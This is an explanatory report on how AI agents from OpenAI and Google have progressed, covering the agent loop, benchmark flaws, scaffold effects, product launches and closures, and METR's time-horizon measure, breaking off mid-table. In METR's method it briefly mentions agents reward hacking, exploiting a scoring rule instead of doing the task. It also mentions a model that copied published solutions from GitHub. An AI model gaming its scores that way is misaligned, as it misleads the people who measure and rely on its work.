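# Are AI agents improving fast enough to matter? The evidence on agents from OpenAI and Google

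## What is an AI agent, and what kind of progress would matter?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as opening a file or running a program, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Given a task, the agent chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until it judges the task done. The theory of software agents goes back to the mid-twentieth century, but agents built on large language models reached a wide public only in 2023. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others now offer them for programming, which has been the main use so far, and for web research and office work.

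Whether these agents are improving fast enough to matter depends on what counts as improvement. Scoring higher on a test, botching fewer jobs and shortening the user's working day are different kinds of improvement. Telling them apart requires knowing something about how agents work and how people test them.

### The agent loop

Suppose a spreadsheet lists March travel costs in cells B2 to B14, with a total in B15 that is too low. The user types a request to fix it. A language model then passes text back and forth with the scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs the loop between them.

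1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools (read cells, write cells) and the user's request.
2. The model returns a request to use a tool: read B2 to B15.
3. The scaffold reads the cells and appends the result to the prompt. The total is 4,310, and its formula adds up only B2 to B12.
4. The model, working from the longer prompt, returns another request: write a formula in B15 that adds up B2 to B14.
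5. The scaffold makes the change and appends the new total, 4,870.
6. The model returns an ordinary message reporting that the old formula missed the last two rows. The message contains no tool request, so the scaffold ends the run and hands control back to the user.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The model's only record of earlier steps is what the scaffold puts in the prompt, so the prompt grows with every action. But each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once. When the history passes a set length, the Codex scaffold replaces it with a shorter version that preserves the gist, a step called compaction.

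The loop stops because the model has stopped calling tools, and nothing in it checks that the total is now right. If the real error was a mistyped hotel bill in row 7, the user still gets the same confident message.

### Why the first agents stalled

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. It was free software that ran GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in a loop much like the one above. The user typed a goal, and GPT-4 split it into smaller tasks and worked through them without further instructions, using a web browser and file storage. AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

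The results were poor. Will Knight of *Wired* asked AutoGPT for a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the right one. Often it repeated one subtask without end. Developers put this down to memory: with no record of what it had already done, the model started the same work again. It also relied on its own output for feedback, so an early mistake became the basis for later steps. And going in circles cost money, since every step was a paid call to GPT-4, at a minimum of about 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written. (A token is a fragment of text; a thousand of them make roughly 750 words.)

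Better scaffolds and larger context windows dealt with some of this. Training also changed. AutoGPT wrapped a loop around a finished model, whereas developers now train models inside such loops with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task of many steps, a program scores the outcome, and training adjusts the model towards the sequences of actions that scored well. This reinforces whatever helped to reach a good outcome, including reading an error message properly, abandoning a dead end, or checking the result before stopping. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe planning, tool use, checking and recovery as moving in this way from the scaffold into the model. They do not expect the scaffold to disappear, and developers still have to decide how much of an agent's behaviour to train in and how much to leave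 to the software around it.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark for programming agents, gives the agent a copy of a real software project from before its developers made a change, along with a written description of that change. The agent edits the code, and a grading program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. To solve the task, the agent must make certain failing tests pass without breaking others that already passed. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

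Benchmarks differ in how they score agents. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, also counts how many actions the agent needs. Its maker, the ARC Prize foundation, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

A benchmark score is reliable only if the tasks are sound. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or discarded 480 of them. In one task, the instruction pointed agents to a folder name, so they reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample", which the agents hadn't been told. Faults like this lower scores, but scores can also be inflated when agents find published answers. One leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved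 only 237 of those once the researchers blocked the site.

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so high that it no longer separates them, and this can happen quickly. When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March, it put frontier AI at 0.26% and humans at 100%. The human figure means that people can solve every game; OpenAI has estimated that the average tester would score 48% under the efficiency rule, at least on the public games. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, a gap too small to help a buyer much in choosing between them.

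A saturated benchmark can also hide large differences between models on its hardest tasks. On the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept, GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, solved 94.9%. On the 51 hardest tasks, Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30. They did about equally well on the rest, most of which were too easy to tell them apart. The two models ran in different scaffolds, though, which may account for some of the difference.

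### The same model in two scaffolds

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold gives every model the same bare interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses. The other uses OpenAI features, built for the company's own models, that preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compact long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the other, which was also cheaper to run. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second scaffold.

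OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, gives the likely reason. The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. AutoGPT had a similar problem with a far weaker model. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning in view, so GPT-5.6 Sol had also learned to rely on the reasoning that the scaffold discarded. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later pointed the same way.

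Comparing scores from different scaffolds makes progress look faster than it was. After Astra's launch, a widely shared comparison set its 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol had run in the standard scaffold. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. In the same scaffold as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous jump in under two months.

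The choice of scaffold also affects comparisons between companies. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at the command line, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, nine points ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 74.4% in a neutral scaffold called Terminus 2. When GPT-5.5 also runs in Terminus 2, it scores 78.2%, and its lead shrinks to less than four points. Each score has a margin of error of about two and a half points.

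Researchers dispute how far this generalises. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does. They say they would be proved wrong if an experiment that ran several models in each of several scaffolds found that the model mattered more. Dan and colleagues ran roughly this experiment, with three models and three scaffolds. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success and the choice of scaffold 0.3%; most of the rest came from the tasks themselves and from chance differences between runs. I don't think this refutes the claim, which is about models of similar strength, because one of the three models was clearly weaker than the others.

 

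METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also found little difference. It compared its own simple scaffolds with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Neither commercial scaffold gave a significantly longer time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can be expected to complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

Most of these results fit a simple pattern. A capable model does much worse when its scaffold withholds something the task needs, such as memory. Otherwise, scaffolds affect token use more than success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of scaffold changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model stayed within eight points of each other. Terminal-Bench results cited by Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) in *Position*,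 a critique of coding benchmarks, don't fit this pattern well. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 58.0% in Claude Code, its own developer's scaffold, and 79.8% in a rival's. Some teams may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues raise that possibility about specialist scaffolds in their own data, where a scaffold that helped some models hurt others.

### Capability, reliability and effect

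Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all. Reliability is whether it does so nearly every time. Effect is whether using it saves time or money, or produces something new. Most benchmark scores measure capability, and only roughly. A score of 90% could mean that an agent always solves the same nine tasks in ten, or that it solves every task nine times in ten. The difference matters a great deal to someone who needs one particular task done every day.

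An agent's score can change when the same test is repeated. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 of 15 retail customer-service tasks, then 13 in a rerun with identical settings. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but a single run would not have shown this variation. Small failure rates also matter more than they sound. An agent that corrects a spreadsheet every working day and succeeds 95% of the time leaves about one wrong total a month, on an unknown date. On longer tasks, the chance of error grows with each step.

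An agent can therefore be capable of doing a task without having a useful effect. Suppose the user could have fixed the March total in ten minutes. Writing the request takes two minutes, and checking the work takes nine because the agent is sometimes wrong. The user has then spent a minute longer than if they had done the task themselves, even though the agent completed it.

Coding agents can also score well on benchmarks and still write code that maintainers reject. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 changes that agents proposed to real software projects, of which maintainers accepted between 35% and 64%, depending on the agent. At the time, headline scores on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed and maintainers reject changes for many reasons. But code can pass every test and still duplicate what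 the project already has or ignore its conventions, and if a reviewer rejects it, the time taken to review it is wasted.

An unreliable agent can still have a large effect. It may be worth running even if it fails many times, as long as its results are easy to check and one success is enough. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof has to be found only once. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks.

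Effect is the hardest of the three to measure, because measuring it requires knowing what would have happened without the agent. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) asked 57 software developers to list their tasks in advance, allowed or forbade AI on each task at random, and compared how long the work took. As Codex and Claude Code spread that year, METR had increasing trouble recruiting developers and keeping them in the study. If the developers who decline or drop out are those who gain most from agents, such a trial will understate the effect.

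## What agents have OpenAI and Google built, and what did they promise?

When METR began that trial, Codex was three months old and OpenAI had launched three other agents since January. Google had been testing agents since the previous December. Several of these products have since closed, but OpenAI or Google usually moved their abilities into another product, often one that more people could use.

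### OpenAI's agents

On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser. A user could ask it to order groceries or book a campsite, and it would try to do so by clicking, scrolling and typing. At first it was available only to subscribers in the United States to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. Operator ran on a model called the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), which combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. At each step CUA received a screenshot, worked out what to do next and returned a mouse or keyboard action. Developers call this computer use. Its advantage is that the agent uses the same buttons and menus as a person, so it needs no special connection to a website or program.

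Operator needed a fair amount of supervision. It handed the browser back to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), and OpenAI trained it to ask before placing an order or sending an email. It refused banking transactions. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) also acknowledged that Operator had trouble with slideshows and calendars, which ruled out much office work.

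OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that, at launch, CUA completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that covers a whole desktop operating system. The previous best was 22.0%, and humans scored 72.4%. On WebArena, which imitates sites such as shops and forums, CUA scored 58.1% against 78.2% for humans. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, it scored 87.0%. Agents built only for browsing had already reached 57.1% on WebArena and 87.0% on WebVoyager. CUA roughly matched them, and the advance was that the same general model could also operate a desktop.

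OpenAI also gave CUA some everyday requests ten times each. CUA built a shopping list in Todoist, a to-do app, on all ten attempts, but found a suitable townhouse on Redfin, a property site, on only three. It found a concert hall in London eight times when the prompt spelled out the hours and pointed to the site's filters, and three times without those hints. A user who gives such hints is doing part of the work. Ten attempts is a small sample, and OpenAI picked the requests to illustrate strengths and weaknesses.

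Deep research followed on 2 February 2025. It searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. Pro subscribers had 100 queries a month at first, and by late April a cheaper version allowed OpenAI to give free users five. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1. But deep research could browse and run code during the test, so some of that gain came from the tools. On GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions that require browsing and other tools, the improvement over the previous best was smaller, from 63.6% to 67.4%. OpenAI warned that the agent sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumour, and often failed to convey how unsure it was.

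Codex began in April 2025 as a free command-line tool. On 16 May, OpenAI released a cloud version to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. It copied the user's project to an isolated machine, edited the code, ran the tests and proposed a change, usually within half an hour. It could work on several tasks at once. It had no internet access while it worked, though from June users could allow it. *Your Robot Dev Team* reports that its model, codex-1, scored 72.1% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI left out 23 tasks that would not run on its systems, according to its *Introducing Codex* (2025). The company's own engineers mostly gave Codex repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming things and writing tests, and OpenAI told users to review all of its code by hand.

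People kept asking Operator for things that deep research did better, so OpenAI merged the two into ChatGPT agent, which it launched on 17 July 2025. It had a virtual computer with a visual browser, a text browser, a command line and connections to services such as Gmail. It could check a calendar, research the clients in it and prepare a briefing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports a score of 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, against 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for humans. OpenAI graded its agent in different spreadsheet software, which may account for a little of the gap. The agent's slideshow feature was still in beta, and the slides could look rudimentary. Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month and those on the cheaper Plus plan got 40. Enterprise customers had to wait until 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's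 *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

None of the browser products lasted long. OpenAI closed Operator's website at the end of August 2025. In October it released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, and announced its end less than nine months later. In early August 2026 it removed ChatGPT agent without advance notice. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work.

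ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026, uses the technology behind Codex for office tasks. It gathers material from a user's files and apps, produces documents, spreadsheets and slides, and can run on a schedule while the user is away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says it can work on a project for hours. By contrast, Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) says tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes. The desktop app offered both ChatGPT Work and Codex on every plan, including the free one. So some of what OpenAI had sold only to its top subscribers in January 2025 was free eighteen months later, at least in limited amounts.

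The replacement did remove some functionality. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a user reported that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but not get past the login, because it no longer let the user take over the browser to sign in. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, which describes a remote browser for "supported public websites". People with the desktop app can instead have the agent operate programs on their own computer.

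The GPT-6 models run inside ChatGPT and Codex rather than as separate products. OpenAI released the first of them, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026 and advertised it as the best computer-use model in the world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 72.6% is not comparable to CUA's 38.1%, because OSWorld 2.0 is a different test from the original.

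### Google's agents

Google started earlier than OpenAI and more cautiously. On 11 December 2024 it released Gemini 2.0, which it called a model for the "agentic era", and presented several agents along with it. One of them, Deep Research, was available to paying subscribers straight away, almost two months before OpenAI released a product of the same name. Google limited the others to selected testers.

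The best known was Project Mariner, an extension for Google's Chrome browser that read the screen and then clicked, scrolled and typed. Google reported a score of 83.5% on WebVoyager. At first Mariner could act only in the tab the user had open, so the user more or less had to sit and watch. In May 2025 Google moved it to virtual machines in the cloud, where it could handle up to ten tasks at once. Google offered this version to American subscribers to AI Ultra, which cost about $250 a month.

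Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026. In a notice reproduced in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026), Google told users that the technology had "voyaged to other Google products" and suggested Gemini Agent for complex tasks. Gemini Agent had been part of the Gemini app since November 2025, initially for Ultra subscribers in the United States. According to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026), many of Mariner's features also went into the Gemini API, which developers use to build on Google's models.

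Developers had been able to use some of this technology since 7 October 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Like CUA, it works from screenshots. Google had tuned the model for browsers and said it was not yet ready to control a whole desktop, which CUA had attempted. Google's model scored 88.9% on WebVoyager, so the launch scores of Mariner, CUA and this model were within about five points of one another over ten months. I would not read that as stagnation, because the benchmark was close to saturation and OpenAI had already said that most of its tasks were fairly simple.

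Jules, Google's counterpart to Codex, also copied a project to a machine in the cloud, and it showed the user a plan before changing any code. Google first presented Jules in December 2024 and opened it to the public on 20 May 2025, four days after OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex. Jules left beta in August, when free users had 15 tasks a day and subscribers had several times as many.

Google released Antigravity, a code editor designed around agents, with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. The programmer can run several agents at once, each with access to the editor, the command line and a browser. The agents produce plans, screenshots and recordings so that the programmer can check their work without reading every step. Google offered the editor as a free preview and let users choose models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as its own. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified,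 four points higher than codex-1 had scored six months earlier, though the two companies ran the test in different scaffolds.

AlphaEvolve, announced on 14 May 2025, has no real equivalent among OpenAI's products. It searches for better algorithms, as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores the result.
2. Gemini models propose changes to the marked parts.
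3. AlphaEvolve runs each new version and scores it.
4. It stores the promising versions and puts some of them in the prompts for the next round.

Google calls this a coding agent, but it fits the definition only loosely, because fixed software runs the loop and the model only writes the proposals. It also works only on tasks where a program can score those proposals. Google first used it on its own data centres, its chips and the training of Gemini. The company then offered early access to academics and, from December 2025, to some cloud customers.

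On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a competitor to GPT-6 intended for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that it was available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. As with GPT-6, the agent is now mostly the model, while the products around it keep changing.

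OpenAI and Google retired their best-known browser agents within about three months of each other. OpenAI stopped selling a browser agent as a separate product, but it evidently still wanted its models to use computers, since it made that the main selling point of GPT-6 Astra. I therefore think it goes too far to conclude from the retirements that clicking through websites was a dead end.

### Why both companies wanted agents

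The plainest reason for building agents is that people will pay for finished work. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, it suggested handing over a month-end budget analysis or a marketing brief, jobs that companies already pay employees to do. Reuters (2026) described the launch as part of an intensifying competition to sell AI tools for professional use. Agents also change how OpenAI charges. A long task uses far more computing than a chat reply, so OpenAI has reason to charge by the amount of work rather than a flat monthly fee. Some business customers paid 30 credits per message for ChatGPT agent, and harder tasks in ChatGPT Work use up more of the customer's allowance.

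Another reason is control over the software that agents use. OpenAI presented CUA as a "universal interface" that could operate any program designed for people. If that works, OpenAI doesn't need permission from every software company or a special connection to each product. It still needed some goodwill from businesses, so it worked with DoorDash, Instacart, Uber and others on Operator, and told them that agents could raise their conversion rates (the share of visitors who buy). Later it built its own browser, Atlas. After Atlas failed, it put a browser inside ChatGPT and offered plugins for Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and similar services.

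Unlike OpenAI, Google already owned Chrome, Android and the Workspace office programs. An agent that books a trip or fills in a form could take users away from all three, and from Google's search page. In the Gemini 2.0 announcement, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented agents as a step towards a "universal assistant". I infer that Google also wanted to protect its existing products, which would explain why it put its first web agent inside its own browser.

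Both companies also hope that agents will do research. OpenAI described its deep research agent as a step towards AI that produces new science, reasoning that a system must be able to synthesise knowledge before it can create any. In October 2025 it set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. Google has already applied AlphaEvolve to the systems that train and run its own models. If agents can speed up the development of better agents, a small lead is worth much more than the subscription income it brings in.

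Competitors also built agents, and judging by release dates, OpenAI and Google were rarely first. Anthropic released computer use for developers in October 2024, three months before Operator, and its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the 22.0% score on OSWorld that CUA beat. It followed with Claude Code, a programming agent, in February 2025 and Claude Cowork, for office tasks, in January 2026, about six months before ChatGPT Work. Microsoft could reach office workers through software they already had. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) notes that Microsoft's Copilot agents were in public preview by the end of 2024. Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and according to PPC Land, GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Amazon released Nova Act, a browser agent for developers, in March 2025, and also sold programming tools. Meta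 had no comparable agent of its own, and in December 2025 it announced a deal to buy Manus, a startup that did.

### What they promised

OpenAI has been fairly punctual in releasing its products. In February 2025 it expected to give Plus subscribers deep research in about a month, and did so in 23 days. It planned to bring Operator's abilities into ChatGPT for more of its customers, and did so within six months. Its predictions about the effects of agents are harder to check.

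The best-known promise came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in a January 2025 blog post that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". ITPro quotes a blunter version, in which 2025 was the year that "agents will work". The blog post's prediction was hedged, and there is no obvious test for when software has joined a workforce. But if Altman meant general office work, the prediction was early. For most of the second half of 2025, OpenAI's main agent for such work was ChatGPT agent, and the standard allowance for a business user was 40 messages a month, or about two per working day, which was probably too few to change a company's output much. By July 2026, more than 5 million people were using Codex every week, over a million of them for work outside software development, which is closer to what Altman described.

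The predictions held up better for programming. At the launch of Codex in May 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that software engineering would look "fundamentally different" by the end of the year (McKay, *Meet Codex*). Many programmers would have dismissed this as late as October. That month Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company and one of the most prominent sceptics, objected on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to talk of a "year of agents" and said that it would be the decade of agents. He argued that an agent should be able to do the work of an employee or an intern. Existing agents could not, because they didn't retain what people told them, were poor at using a computer and had too many other shortcomings. He thought fixing these problems would take about ten years. He had also just written a small language-model project, nanochat, largely by hand, because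 coding agents kept misunderstanding his unusual code and adding clutter to it.

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. In January 2026 he wrote that he had still done about 80% of his programming himself in November, with agents doing the rest, and that the proportions had reversed by December. In February he added that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically had since. So Brockman's deadline was about right for at least one expert who had been publicly unconvinced. METR's difficulty in finding developers willing to work without AI also supports this. But Karpathy was writing about code, not withdrawing his ten-year estimate for an agent that could stand in for an employee, and his complaint about memory applies well beyond programming.

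Google's promise of an "agentic era" is almost impossible to assess because it had no deadline. Pichai promised models that could think several steps ahead and act for the user under supervision. Google has built such models, and Mariner was a working example from the start. But Mariner remained an experiment for seventeen months and then closed. Ordinary users had to wait for its abilities to appear in other products, often behind an expensive subscription.

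The largest and most recent claim came at OpenAI's press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that the company considered Astra the likely start of AGI and pitched it to businesses as a way for employees to stop clicking and typing altogether. The charter's definition concerns most paid work and requires a system to do that work largely on its own. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 cannot establish the claim, because a benchmark of software tasks covers only a small part of that work.

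| Period | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | No general agent on sale | Deep Research; Project Mariner (closed May 2026); Jules (testers only) |
| January–June 2025 | Operator (absorbed into ChatGPT agent, July 2025); deep research; Codex | AlphaEvolve; Jules opens to the public |
| July–December 2025 | ChatGPT agent (removed August 2026); Atlas browser (closed August 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use; Gemini Agent; Antigravity |
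| 2026 | ChatGPT Work, which shares a desktop app with Codex (July); GPT-6 Astra (September) | Gemini 4 Argon (announced September, general release October) |

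## How fast is the length of task that agents can finish growing?

OpenAI's scores on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 don't show how fast agents are improving, because the two tests differ. Most benchmarks have this problem, since a harder test replaces each one once the best agents saturate it, and scores start low again. METR's time horizon is an attempt at a scale that remains comparable when tests change. It measures tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes in early 2023, and GPT-6 Astra's was about a working week in autumn 2026.

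### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its results, describes the method in roughly this order:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them. They range from looking up a fact to jobs of about 30 hours, and a program scores each result.
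2. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same tasks from the same instructions as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful ones, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
3. METR runs the agent six times on every task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task, and correct the scores.
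4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at any length of task.
5. METR reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the agent's 50% and 80% time horizons.

The curve is a logistic one, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

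log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and p is the agent's chance of success. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. A more capable agent has a higher α. The log odds fall by the slope, β, each time the task doubles in length. Setting the left side to zero gives the 50% horizon, 2^(α/β).

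An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.386, so the 80% horizon lies 1.386/β doublings below the 50% horizon. If the slope β were 0.7, for example, that would be about two doublings, making the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would then have an 80% horizon of about one hour, a 33% chance of finishing an eight-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a sixteen-hour one. Its 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes, though METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

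Real slopes can be flatter than that. In *tdko's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) relayed METR's first figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure is less than a fifth of the 50% figure, which implies a slope of about 0.56.

The same two-parameter curve gives both the 50% and 80% horizons, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) concedes that an agent that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. Suppose the four-hour agent improves only on long tasks, so that the fitted slope flattens to 0.5 and the 50% horizon rises to six hours. Its 80% horizon then falls from about 61 minutes to about 53, even if it does just as well on one-hour tasks as before. METR says that a more flexible curve would be better, but that it kept the simple one partly to make the method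 easy to follow.

The formula also doesn't describe how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared its curve with exponential decay, in which every extra minute of human work carries the same risk of failure. Under exponential decay, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The models ranked in much the same order under both curves, and their horizons were similar in size. The paper concludes that a horizon is a compact summary of results on one benchmark. That seems right, since a four-hour horizon depends on the tasks and the people who timed them as well as on the agent.

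### The growth rate and its revisions

METR plots the 50% horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. If the points fall on a straight line, horizons are doubling at regular intervals. METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so a straight line would not be a product of the method. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, an exponential trend fitted the points much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

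If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so small differences in doubling time become large differences in annual growth.

| Published | Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
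| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent models, with longer tasks added | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Part of the acceleration shown in the table comes from changes to the tasks. For models since 2023, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports a doubling time of 165 days on the old task suite and 131 days on the new one, over the same years and with mostly the same models. To make the new suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new suite and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The margins of error for the two rates overlap (129 to 211 days on the old suite, 107 to 161 on the new one), and for the whole period since 2019 the doubling time is close to 196 days on both suites, which METR rounds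 to seven months.

The evidence for a speed-up around 2024 is better, because the speed-up appears within a single suite of tasks. On Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time is 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the January update, put growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable fraction of computing spending. This is presumably because a developer can quickly multiply a small training budget, but a large one can grow only as fast as total spending.

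That slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's next update. It added tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than anything in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the main results, citing the news site The Information. Recent models, GPT-6 Astra among them, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. (The same models still fell short of people on tasks that need judgement, and OpenAI has found a similar gap in its own data.)

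A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the two January figures. The tasks have changed again, so the difference from 89 days is not evidence of a slowdown.

Comparing two models directly gives a rough check without a trend line. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, and its Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon thirteen months later was about eleven times longer, which is also a doubling every 3.7 months, although Astra's figure comes from a different suite. Other pairs would give other answers. Still, a doubling every three and a half to four and a half months seems a fair description of the period since early 2025,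 and seven months looks out of date.

### OpenAI, Google and their rivals

METR's figure for a model depends on the task suite used, so the table below compares each model only with a rival tested on the same suite. "Older" is the suite METR used until January 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Release | Model | 50% horizon | Best rival at the time | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) | – | 1.1 |
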